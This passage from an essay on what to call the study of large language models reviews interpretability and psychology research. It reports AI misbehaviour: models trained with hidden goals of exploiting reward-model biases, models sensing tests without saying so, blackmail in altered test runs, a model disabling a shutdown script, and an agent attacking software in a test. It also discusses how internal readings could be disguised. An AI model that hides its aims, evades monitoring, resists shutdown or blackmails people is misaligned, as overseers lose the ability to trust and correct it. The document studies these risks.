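This makes the name a poor guide to method. The shutdown study tested a proposed explanation by changing one thing and checking the result, so it could count as machine psychology by the standards of Hagendorff and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues state that their goal is to "reverse engineer" models, which is close to the ambition Nanda sets aside when he uses the term "model biology".

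Critics of the pivot replied that important discoveries rarely come from projects chosen for their usefulness. Darwin, for example, could hardly have explained in advance what the theory of evolution would be good for. Nanda agrees that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it, but he thinks the field already has too much of it because researchers enjoy it. That claim is hard to check, and the disagreement depends partly on how much time people think is left before AI becomes dangerous.

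### Models with a planted flaw

"Model organism" is a separate phrase, in which "model" means a stand-in. Biologists use it for species such as the fruit fly and the mouse, which are easy to keep, breed quickly and can teach us about other animals. In AI safety research, a model organism is usually an AI model that researchers have given a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can study the flaw under controlled conditions. The closest equivalent in biology is a mouse whose genes researchers have altered to give it a human disease.

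The main advantage is that the researchers know what is wrong with the model, so they can tell whether an investigation has found it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there is a hidden goal to find. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model a hidden goal and had several teams try to discover it. Most succeeded. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features much as the replacement model does.

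Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a model in which researchers had planted a flaw of this kind. It had been trained to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias was towards recipes that contain chocolate, and when a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". The features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. But the flaw had more than one mechanism. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", yet most of the push towards "chocolate" came from elsewhere, apparently from a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up.

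Other researchers use the phrase for a model that is just small and convenient. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Evan Hubinger and colleagues for the method, but its "organism" is a tiny language model with no planted flaw. The study uses translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, and tests the model on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script. The researchers can measure every quantity in their theory in this small system, whereas they have to rely on indirect measures for commercial models.

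Both uses raise the question of whether the findings apply to other models. Biologists have good reason to expect some results from flies to hold in humans, because the two species inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. A planted flaw may have nothing in common with one that arises in ordinary training, even if the two models behave alike. Shared architecture and similar training text make some resemblance likely, but researchers have to check for it. Nanda prefers to study ordinary models for this reason and wants a stronger justification for work on constructed ones.

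### Where a model is unlike an organism

Organisms reproduce, and natural selection works because their offspring vary and inherit some of the variation. A model has no offspring in this sense. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write out the rule that changes its weights at each step of training:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

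The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Training uses the gradient to calculate which way to move every weight, whereas evolution depends on useful variations turning up by chance.

The difference affects what counts as an explanation. A biologist can often explain an organ by how it helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. A mechanism in a model exists because it reduced error or earned reward in training, or as a by-product of something that did. Anyone who takes "organism" literally may expect a model to have a survival instinct, though training does not directly select for one. A model could still acquire one by imitating the people in its training text, or because staying switched on helped it finish tasks, but researchers would need evidence that a particular model had done so.

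Researchers can also copy a model exactly, whereas biologists have to inbreed mice for many generations to get nearly identical animals. Exact copies make the replays in section 3 possible, but they don't help researchers generalise to other networks, because a thousand copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku are still a sample of one model.

A researcher who has a model's weights can record everything that happens in it. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a theory of these networks is complexity rather than opacity. This makes "microscope", Anthropic's word for its tools, slightly misleading. A microscope lets biologists see cells they couldn't see before, but Anthropic's researchers could already read every number in Claude. Their tools summarize those numbers in a form a person can follow, and the summary depends on choices about what to group and drop.

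Borrowed words can also suggest parts that aren't there. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the word "neuron" held the field back. Scientists can isolate and measure real neurons, so researchers assumed that an artificial neuron would also be a meaningful unit. Features are an attempt to find better units. Lindsey and colleagues compare them to cells but warn against taking the comparison too literally, because a cell has a clear boundary, while their idea of a feature is "fuzzy" and changes as their tools improve.

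### The case for a physics of models

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* makes the same complaint about "vector", a word from physics. Even so, several researchers think the field needs ideas from physics as well as biology. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that the biological approach adds to the complexity it is meant to explain, since it produces millions of features that can combine in an astronomical number of ways. Physicists faced a similar problem with gases and found that they could describe a gas well enough for most purposes with a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, instead of following each molecule. The post suggests that comparable laws might exist for LLMs and cites evidence that different networks follow similar paths in training and end up with similar representations.

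Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour, in which interpretability would be the biology of deep learning and "learning mechanics" its physics. Learning mechanics would use mathematics to predict broad properties of training and of the finished network. Some such regularities already exist. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's error to its size, often in the form

error = a × size^(−b)

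If b were 0.08, a model ten times larger would have about 17 per cent less error. A company could use this to decide how large a model to train, but not to find out whether the model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas or whether it will help someone build a bomb.

A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* similarly objected that safety failures often lie in small, messy details, and that if a one-sentence rhyme can get round a model's safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of weights will miss the problem. The commenter also thought the post contrasted biology and physics too neatly, because some biologists use statistical physics and some physicists study sudden, irregular changes. The post's author replied that a law can guide research without being precise enough to act on, just as the rule against perpetual motion guides engineers. *Is AI Physical?* adds that theoretical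 physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, which may serve them badly when they study models trained on messy web data.

Physics could still help biologists of models know when a mechanism found in one network should appear in another, which they can't learn by tracing one prompt at a time. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will give interpretability firmer foundations in this way. For now this is mostly a hope, since the best-understood cases are much simpler than an LLM.

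Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, uses a third name, "physics of AI", for work that starts with very small networks and records what happens in them before trying to explain it. Liu accepts that some effects will shrink or disappear in large models, but bets that others will grow or reappear in a different form. Liu uses the name to show that the work is new, but would be happy to call it "interpretability" if other researchers came to use that word broadly enough to include it.

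## Digital neuroscience: the model as a brain that can be read

Tracing the step from Dallas to Texas shows how a model reached an answer. When Karnofsky wrote about digital neuroscience on Cold Takes, he instead wanted to find out the aims of a powerful AI system that might be hiding them.

A safe system and a skilled deceiver may behave the same way on every test. Karnofsky's example is the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while his sport was cracking down on drugs but turned out to have hidden his drug use unusually well. Karnofsky also borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are schemers who know how to impress a child in an interview. In this comparison, digital neuroscience would let the child read the candidates' minds.

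### Four outcomes and a forecast

Karnofsky described four ways this research might turn out:

- Failure: networks keep growing more complex, and researchers find them about as hard to learn from as human brains.
- Basic mind-reading: researchers can tell whether a system has internal "beliefs" that contradict its statements, or is pursuing a goal nobody intended. They get a warning but may not be able to fix the problem.
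- Advanced mind-reading: researchers understand in detail why a system does what it does and how any bad aims arose, and can adjust it until they have verified that none remain.
- Mind-writing: researchers alter the "digital brain" directly, instead of rewarding and penalising its behaviour.

Karnofsky's forecast depended on how long researchers would have before transformative AI, which could dramatically speed up science and technology. He expected them to achieve at least basic mind-reading if they had several decades, and put the chance at about 50/50 if they had less than one.

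If developers use these readings to shut down or retrain every system whose insides look dangerous, they may end up selecting systems whose insides only look safe. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are deceptive and a reading detects 9 of them. A developer who discards those 9 is left with one deceptive system among 91, which is a great improvement. A developer who instead retrains the 9 until their readings come out clean may make some of them honest but change others only in what the reading detects. Karnofsky thought a system would find it a good deal harder to disguise its own "digital brain" than to behave deceptively. But in this example, retraining could produce the disguise without any system trying to.

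### States that can be false

Digital neuroscience commits its users to more than biology does, because it requires that a network have internal states with content and that researchers be able to decode that content. A belief can be mistaken because it is about something, whereas a kidney can only work well or badly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes the neuroscientific view when it compares activations to activity in the human brain and says they "encode Claude's thoughts".

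Researchers who label a feature "Texas" already accept that it has some kind of content, but lie detection needs more. A network that reads a novel about a bank robbery has to represent the robbery without believing that it happened or planning one. To catch a lie, researchers would have to find the state that serves as the system's own view and show that the system said something different. None of this requires consciousness. Karnofsky uses "aim" in the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate, by calculating and planning towards it.

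### What neuroscience missed in a microprocessor

Human neuroscience is a discouraging precedent, and Karnofsky himself used it as his example of failure. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether poor data could explain that failure, using perfect data in the experiment described in section 5.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Jonas and Kording could record the state of all 3,510 of its transistors. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The circuit that adds them is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

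The neuroscientists' methods recovered almost none of this. One analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The few hundred others included the "Donkey Kong transistors", which stopped only that game, but identifying them did not reveal the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. The simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so more data would not have helped.

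This weakens a common argument for optimism about LLMs, because Jonas and Kording had the same great advantages over neuroscientists that LLM researchers have. LLM researchers can record every activation in a model, change any of them and run the same text again, while a neuroscientist records a small sample of neurons in a brain that will have changed by the next trial.

LLM researchers have two advantages that Jonas and Kording lacked. First, a short prompt comes closer to isolating a single operation than a video game does, because a game uses many of a chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. Second, LLMs are trained largely on text, so their internal states may translate into words. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 depend on this.

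### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The "verbalizer" receives an activation, a long list of numbers from one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, which they can achieve only if the description carries information about the activation. The measure of success is

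fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions can score well on this measure without being true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers made this less likely by first training both on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

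The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. They mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for suspicions that the model did not voice. In a test that gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning that the situation might be staged, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more widely, they sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response as aware if the situation was described as a test at any of them. More than 5 per cent of responses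 counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. In real coding sessions the rate was 4 per cent (2 of 50 conversations), and both conversations were about designing evaluations.

The researchers could not check these readings directly, because "the model's true belief is unobservable", so they changed things that ought to affect that belief. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. It rose when they strengthened an internal pattern linked to being tested and fell when they weakened that pattern. The measure therefore seems to track the model's suspicion, but a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a test.

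The descriptions also contain many fabrications. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several points. They derived these rules from claims about the text, which anyone can check against it, and have to assume that the rules also hold for claims about what the model believes. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so reading every point is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

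### The words a model is ready to say

The second study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), uses global workspace theory as well as the general comparison between models and brains. According to this theory, many specialised brain processes work unconsciously and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude.

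People can usually report what they are conscious of, so the researchers searched for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

h is the activation at some layer of the network. J, the Jacobian, measures how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, at the same point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. W is the matrix the model uses to convert its final layer into word scores, and norm and softmax rescale the results. Averaging shows what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one context.

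In the middle layers, about 25 of these word patterns are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. They affect the model's answers far more than that share suggests. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6. In 50 questions that required a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

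Other tasks bypass these patterns. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This division between flexible reasoning and automatic skill is the main reason for comparing the patterns to a workspace.

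The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, assessed the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They wrote that swapping the contents of a workspace remains "a dream for neuroscientists". They also pointed out that the brain's workspace relies on loops of activity, while signals pass through an LLM's layers in one direction, and that Claude has no body or lasting memory of its conversations.

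Erik Hoel, another neuroscientist, was less impressed. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel argues that the study drops most of the requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally go with being reportable. He also notes that an older and simpler tool, the logit lens, finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but in a model with a planted goal of pleasing reward models, their new lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither. Hoel's objection about the dropped requirements is a good reason to be careful with the word "workspace", and with "conscious", which appears more than 200 times in the paper according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). The objection doesn't affect the result with the spider and the ant, which is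 just as useful for reading a model if the word "workspace" is dropped.

### How far the forecast has come true

Four years after Karnofsky's post, researchers have achieved part of basic mind-reading. They can sometimes detect a suspicion or a planted goal that a model does not mention, and show that it affects what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar blackmail test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 when the researchers removed these and related patterns. In most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion explains only some of its good behaviour.

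A reading that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name, and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts are related. A misbehaviour that a model has practised enough might also bypass the workspace, as writing Spanish does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. Advanced mind-reading would mean verifying that a system has no bad aims, and neither study comes close to that.

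Mind-writing is possible in a small way. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the network's state directly, but only for that run. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to make a lasting change. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. Later, in tasks without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst. The lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" while the model was reading the task. Removing those patterns raised the score back to 0.22, which suggests that they caused most of the improvement.

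Karnofsky meant "mind-writing" to cover direct changes to a network, so this training on text only partly qualifies. It also makes the worry about selection more concrete, because it made the model more honest but also changed what the lens shows. A developer who has trained the word "honestly" into a model's workspace can no longer treat its appearance there as independent evidence that the model is honest.

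### Whether behaviour is enough

Dehaene and Naccache think that tools like the lens can settle whether LLMs merely parrot words, a question that behaviour leaves open. They cite an LLM trained only on the written moves of chess games, in which a researcher found a representation of the board and an estimate of the opponent's skill. Someone who saw only the model's moves could have suspected this but would have struggled to rule out clever imitation.

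Yet both of Anthropic's methods depend on studying behaviour. The Jacobian lens defines an internal state by what it disposes the model to say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their readings by changing the model's input in ways that should change its beliefs, much as a controlled experiment in machine psychology would. Researchers still need such experiments to find out what a reading of a network's insides means.

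Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that it would take fewer resources to ask the model afterwards whether it thinks it was in a test. They prefer their own method because the question might prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. The second reason is Karnofsky's original argument. However, the verbalizer might lie as well, since it starts as a copy of the model. The researchers expect it to be more honest because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully.

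They have some evidence for this from the model that other researchers trained to please reward models and to hide that goal (section 5). When a verbalizer made from that same model read activations from just before the middle of the network, it still mentioned the hidden goal, sometimes even in response to general questions. Verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's biases but not the goal behind them, so an auditor who read only that layer would have missed the goal.

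## The model as an instrument: the case against names that imply a mind

Researchers who read a model's activations report finding suspicions, thoughts and hidden goals. Critics objected to such language long before LLMs existed. In April 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding".

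McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and thought they most misled the people who chose them. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post named after McDermott's paper, Paine (2009) recalls that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he was ridiculing. His test is harder to apply to an LLM, because nobody wrote its parts or can read the code to see what G0034 does.

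### From a name to a finding

The same complaint applies to the names of whole fields. "AI psychometrics" suggests that models have traits to measure. A researcher who accepts this chooses a questionnaire that scores every respondent on each trait. The score then looks like evidence that the model has the trait, although the questionnaire would have produced a score either way.

A program that answers a personality questionnaire at random will average about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 for every trait, and so count as moderately extraverted and moderately neurotic under the usual scoring rules. Psychologists can ignore this problem when they test people, because they have plenty of other evidence that some people are more sociable than others. Researchers who test a model first need to find out whether it has any trait to measure.

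Names taken from living things carry a similar risk. Someone who thinks of Gemini as an organism may see self-preservation when it disables a shutdown script. But Nanda calls his own work "model biology", and his team still tested the less exciting explanation and traced the behaviour to confusing instructions.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to test. Examples include the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" and the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset". Machines beat the human scores on both, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Yet models could do well on many of these tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. The essay's low assessment of what machines could do in 2021 is out of date, but its point that naming a test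 after a skill doesn't make it measure that skill applies to strong models as much as to weak ones.

### Bob, BOT and Burundi

Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) applies the objection to everyday words such as "knows" and "believes". In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, a question-answering system built on an LLM, and gets the same answer. It seems natural to say that both knew.

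Bob understands that a person has asked him something, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could look at a map if she doubted him. BOT adds hidden text before Alice's question and passes both to the model. The hidden text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever AI agent and gives a few sample exchanges. The model then predicts how this script would continue. Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next, as when a model continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", is different from knowing a fact such as where Burundi is.

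Shanahan doesn't want to ban the ordinary shorthand. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody takes it literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Shanahan worries that people forget they are using shorthand when they talk about LLMs. The shorthand is easier to mistake for a literal description with an LLM than with a mail server, because telling an LLM to think step by step did improve its answers.

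In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that his subject was when the word "belief" is appropriate. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he meant an LLM is only a text predictor and could never have beliefs. He suggests that the word's original use is for creatures that find things out and change what they do. A friend who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks the word needs less caution as systems gain the ability to see, search the web, run code or control a robot, so his objection weakens as they improve.

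### Libraries, markets and grain

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a basic mistake to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare them instead to two kinds of technology. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, lets people use information that others have gathered. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, condenses information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. The price of a loaf of bread, for example, sums up a great deal about harvests, wages and fuel that the buyer never has to learn. Large models similarly summarise text and pictures, and also let people rework what they summarise. Their co-author Shalizi (2025) describes LLMs as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

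On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The chatbot's personality is a convenient fiction. Farrell and colleagues group it with Hercules, Peter Rabbit and the other fictional agents through whom people have always passed on information.

The comparison changes what researchers would ask. Section 2 described eight models that rated the world as less safe than people do. A psychologist might ask what the models believe about danger, while someone who saw them as cultural technologies would ask whose writing the ratings summarise and what the raters rewarded during post-training. One model's ratings dropped after post-training, which is compatible with either approach.

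This view also draws attention to what a summary leaves out and who loses by it. *AI as social technology*, a later essay that builds on this work, gives the example of the Chicago grain trade in the nineteenth century. Dealers sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed. Similarly, a large model works best on the cases most common in its training data. People with unusual circumstances may get worse answers, often with no warning, and this would be unfair to them even if the model had no attitude towards them. Names that direct attention to a model's mind make this easier to overlook.

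### What readers take from the words

Many critics also assume that human-like language misleads the public. The experiments on this have had mixed results.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 American adults read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about either LLMs or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. Some read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a plain version in which nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

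The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if the wording mattered and if it didn't. The results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For the LLM articles alone, they favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five and gave weak evidence of an effect on one. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and afterwards had a lower opinion of its effect on society. That result was about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had changed their views than if it hadn't. One sitting was therefore long enough to change people's opinions, but human-like wording made little or no difference.

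Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, report a similar finding about trust. Their 954 participants read about invented AI products and, overall, trusted them no more when they were described in human-like terms. Neither study's participants were asked whether they thought the AI had a mind.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 470 American adults watch one of three videos, each about five minutes long, or no video. The videos presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions and were otherwise much the same. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

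| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and they found the same effect with 604 new participants nine months later. The effect is modest, since even people who watched the companion video gave emotional capacities low ratings.

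These results are compatible if what a text claims matters more than its vocabulary. The companion video claimed that LLMs could be social partners, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the wording and kept the claims. A field's name falls between a claim and a mere choice of words. "AI psychiatry" is not a claim, but it makes it easy for journalists to write about disturbed machines. None of these studies tested the name of a field or its effect on researchers, who were McDermott's main concern.

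Chen and colleagues also found that people who had watched the tool video trusted LLMs' answers more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7). Neither the tool video nor the machine video changed how much of a mind people thought LLMs had, but the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Someone who wants the public to be careful with chatbots might therefore do better to explain how they work than to call them tools.

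### BERTology and LLM-ology

After Google released BERT in 2018, some researchers began, half jokingly, to call the study of how it worked "BERTology", a name that doesn't mention a mind. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) describes a well-known example from 2019. Ian Tenney and colleagues trained simple classifiers on BERT's successive layers to see what information each contained. They could recover a word's part of speech from the early layers, but relied more on later layers to work out what a pronoun referred to. Many older language systems that engineers had built by hand also handled grammar before meaning. The researchers didn't need a view about BERT's mind to do this work or to understand the result.

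Trott uses "LLM-ology" for the same kind of study applied to LLMs in general. Its "behaviourist" branch examines outputs, and its "internalist" branch examines what happens inside the model. One objection is that LLMs are tools, and nobody runs experiments on toaster ovens. Trott replies that toasters have designers who know how they work, but that if someone had connected some wires by accident and found burnt toast, people would have rushed to find out what had happened.

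Another objection is that each new model makes research on the last one obsolete. Trott grants that this has force but thinks people should try to understand systems they are already using so widely. BERTology supports both sides, since few people now need to know what BERT's fifth layer does, but researchers still use probing. Trott also concedes that a probe may find information that the network never uses. Experiments that change a model's internal states, such as replacing Texas with California in section 5, help to answer this concern.

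The main advantage of a neutral name is that it leaves researchers free to choose what to compare an LLM to. Trott wonders whether an individual human mind is the right comparison at all. An LLM might be more like a chorus, a society, a network of fungi or a physical system that moves between states. Farrell and colleagues later developed something close to the society comparison, which a researcher who started from "psychology" would have been less likely to think of.

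But a neutral name gives researchers little guidance. A newcomer who hears "machine psychology" knows to look to psychology for experimental controls, but "LLM-ology" indicates only the subject of study. Trott has to explain its two branches by analogy with cognitive psychology and neuroscience. He has tested GPT-3 for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know or believe, to find out how much of this ability can be learned from language alone. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) examines a different practice, using models to replace human participants. In Trott's test, GPT-3's answers reflected what characters knew to some extent, though less than people's did. Trott says that this could be a sign of an emerging ability or of a poor test. A psychologist would have faced the same choice, so the neutral name did not remove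 the problem of interpretation. Trott helps more by advising researchers to state which ability they mean to measure, justify the test and limit their conclusions accordingly.

"Evaluation" is plainer still and suits work that tests whether a model is good enough for a job. It fits less well when the aim is to explain why two models with the same score make different mistakes. It also leaves no obvious place for asking what researchers owe a model. If models can suffer, researchers who call all their work evaluation may be slow to notice.

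### The opposite mistake

Refusing to use mental terms can be a bias too. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call it anthropocentric bias and distinguish two forms. In one, researchers conclude that a model lacks an ability when it failed for an incidental reason, as with the nested sentences in section 2. In the other, researchers deny that a model really has an ability because its method differs from ours. It would be strange, for instance, to say that Claude can't add because it doesn't carry the one (section 5).

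A related criticism applies to Farrell and colleagues' claim that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply generate text. The claim is partly about what happens inside the network, so researchers can test it. In 2022 Shanahan wrote that people could fully trust an LLM's unaided reasoning only if someone reverse engineered it and found a mechanism that followed the steps of the logic. Lindsey and colleagues have since found something like this in the Dallas example (section 5). This doesn't show that Claude believes anything about Texas. But the description "it predicts likely words", though true, would not have led anyone to expect the model to answer "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the middle step.

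*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fluent talk about feelings is not enough to show that a system has any, and that it is safer to treat such talk as role-play. It treats whether artificial minds are possible as a separate question, though both camps sometimes confuse the two. Someone who accepts the point about role-play can still think such minds are possible and worth investigating on their own terms.

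### When the tool goes to look

Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI systems were very far from the human ability to perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their picture of it. They compared LLMs to library card catalogues. This view is hard to maintain for the LLM agents of 2026, because a coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. When someone asks whether the program works, the agent can check, as Shanahan's friend does with the pot. By Shanahan's own standard, "belief" now needs fewer caveats for such a system, at least when it is talking about the program.

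The comparison to a card catalogue also doesn't account for Mythos 5's attempt to attack someone's software during a test in July 2026 (section 4). Asking what the model was trying to achieve and which systems it could reach along the way would have helped to anticipate that. These questions about aims would be hard to replace with questions about the distribution of words in its training data.

The same incident shows the risk of using mental terms loosely. Anyone who took what Mythos 5 said about the harm of an attack as a statement of its values would have expected it to hold back, and would have been wrong. The term "goal" was a better guide to its behavior than "belief" or "values".

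The more developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, the less the contents of the library explain what it does. A defender of the library comparison could say that the network is still a cultural technology and that only the software around it makes it an agent. That argument works well for BOT, where a hidden script turned a text predictor into a conversationalist, but less well for a model trained on such rewards. Shanahan argued in 2022 that post-training only slightly skews a model's predictions towards words that human raters would approve of. But a model rewarded for getting programs to run is learning which words will succeed, and that is not a fact about anything people have written.

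All of this is compatible with treating models as instruments. Engineers say that an autopilot is trying to hold its altitude, and they test it thoroughly without wondering what it feels. A company that expects an audit will think about what the tax office wants, and this usually improves its predictions, even though *AI as social technology* denies that markets and bureaucracies have anything that could reasonably be called intentions.

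## Do the names pick out different methods? Anxiety and emotion studied in five ways

Researchers have looked for anxiety in language models by giving them a questionnaire, running an experiment, having long conversations with them as a psychiatrist would, and examining their activations. Sceptics have explained many of the results without supposing that any model is anxious. If the competing names stand for different methods, the differences should be easy to see here, because everyone is studying roughly the same thing.

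### A questionnaire after a war story

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) tests whether frightening text changes GPT-4's score on a standard self-report anxiety questionnaire, and whether a relaxation exercise changes it back. The questionnaire has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", which people rate from 1 to 4 according to how they feel at that moment, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a total of 37 or less counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more as high anxiety.

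GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when it saw only the statements. The researchers then put a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, before each statement. Across five such accounts the average was 67.8, with the lowest score after a car accident and the highest, 77.2, after a military story. When a mindfulness exercise followed the account, the average fell to 44.4. After the military story, however, exercises about a sunset and a winter scene each lowered the score only to 70.

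The study used neutral texts as a control to test whether emotional content caused the changes in GPT-4's anxiety score. The neutral texts raised the score less than any of the traumatic accounts did and lowered it less than the exercises did, so GPT-4's answers do respond to emotional content. It is less clear whose anxiety the answers describe. The instructions asked about GPT-4's own current state, but "I am tense" came straight after someone's first-person story, and the model may have answered as the person in the story.

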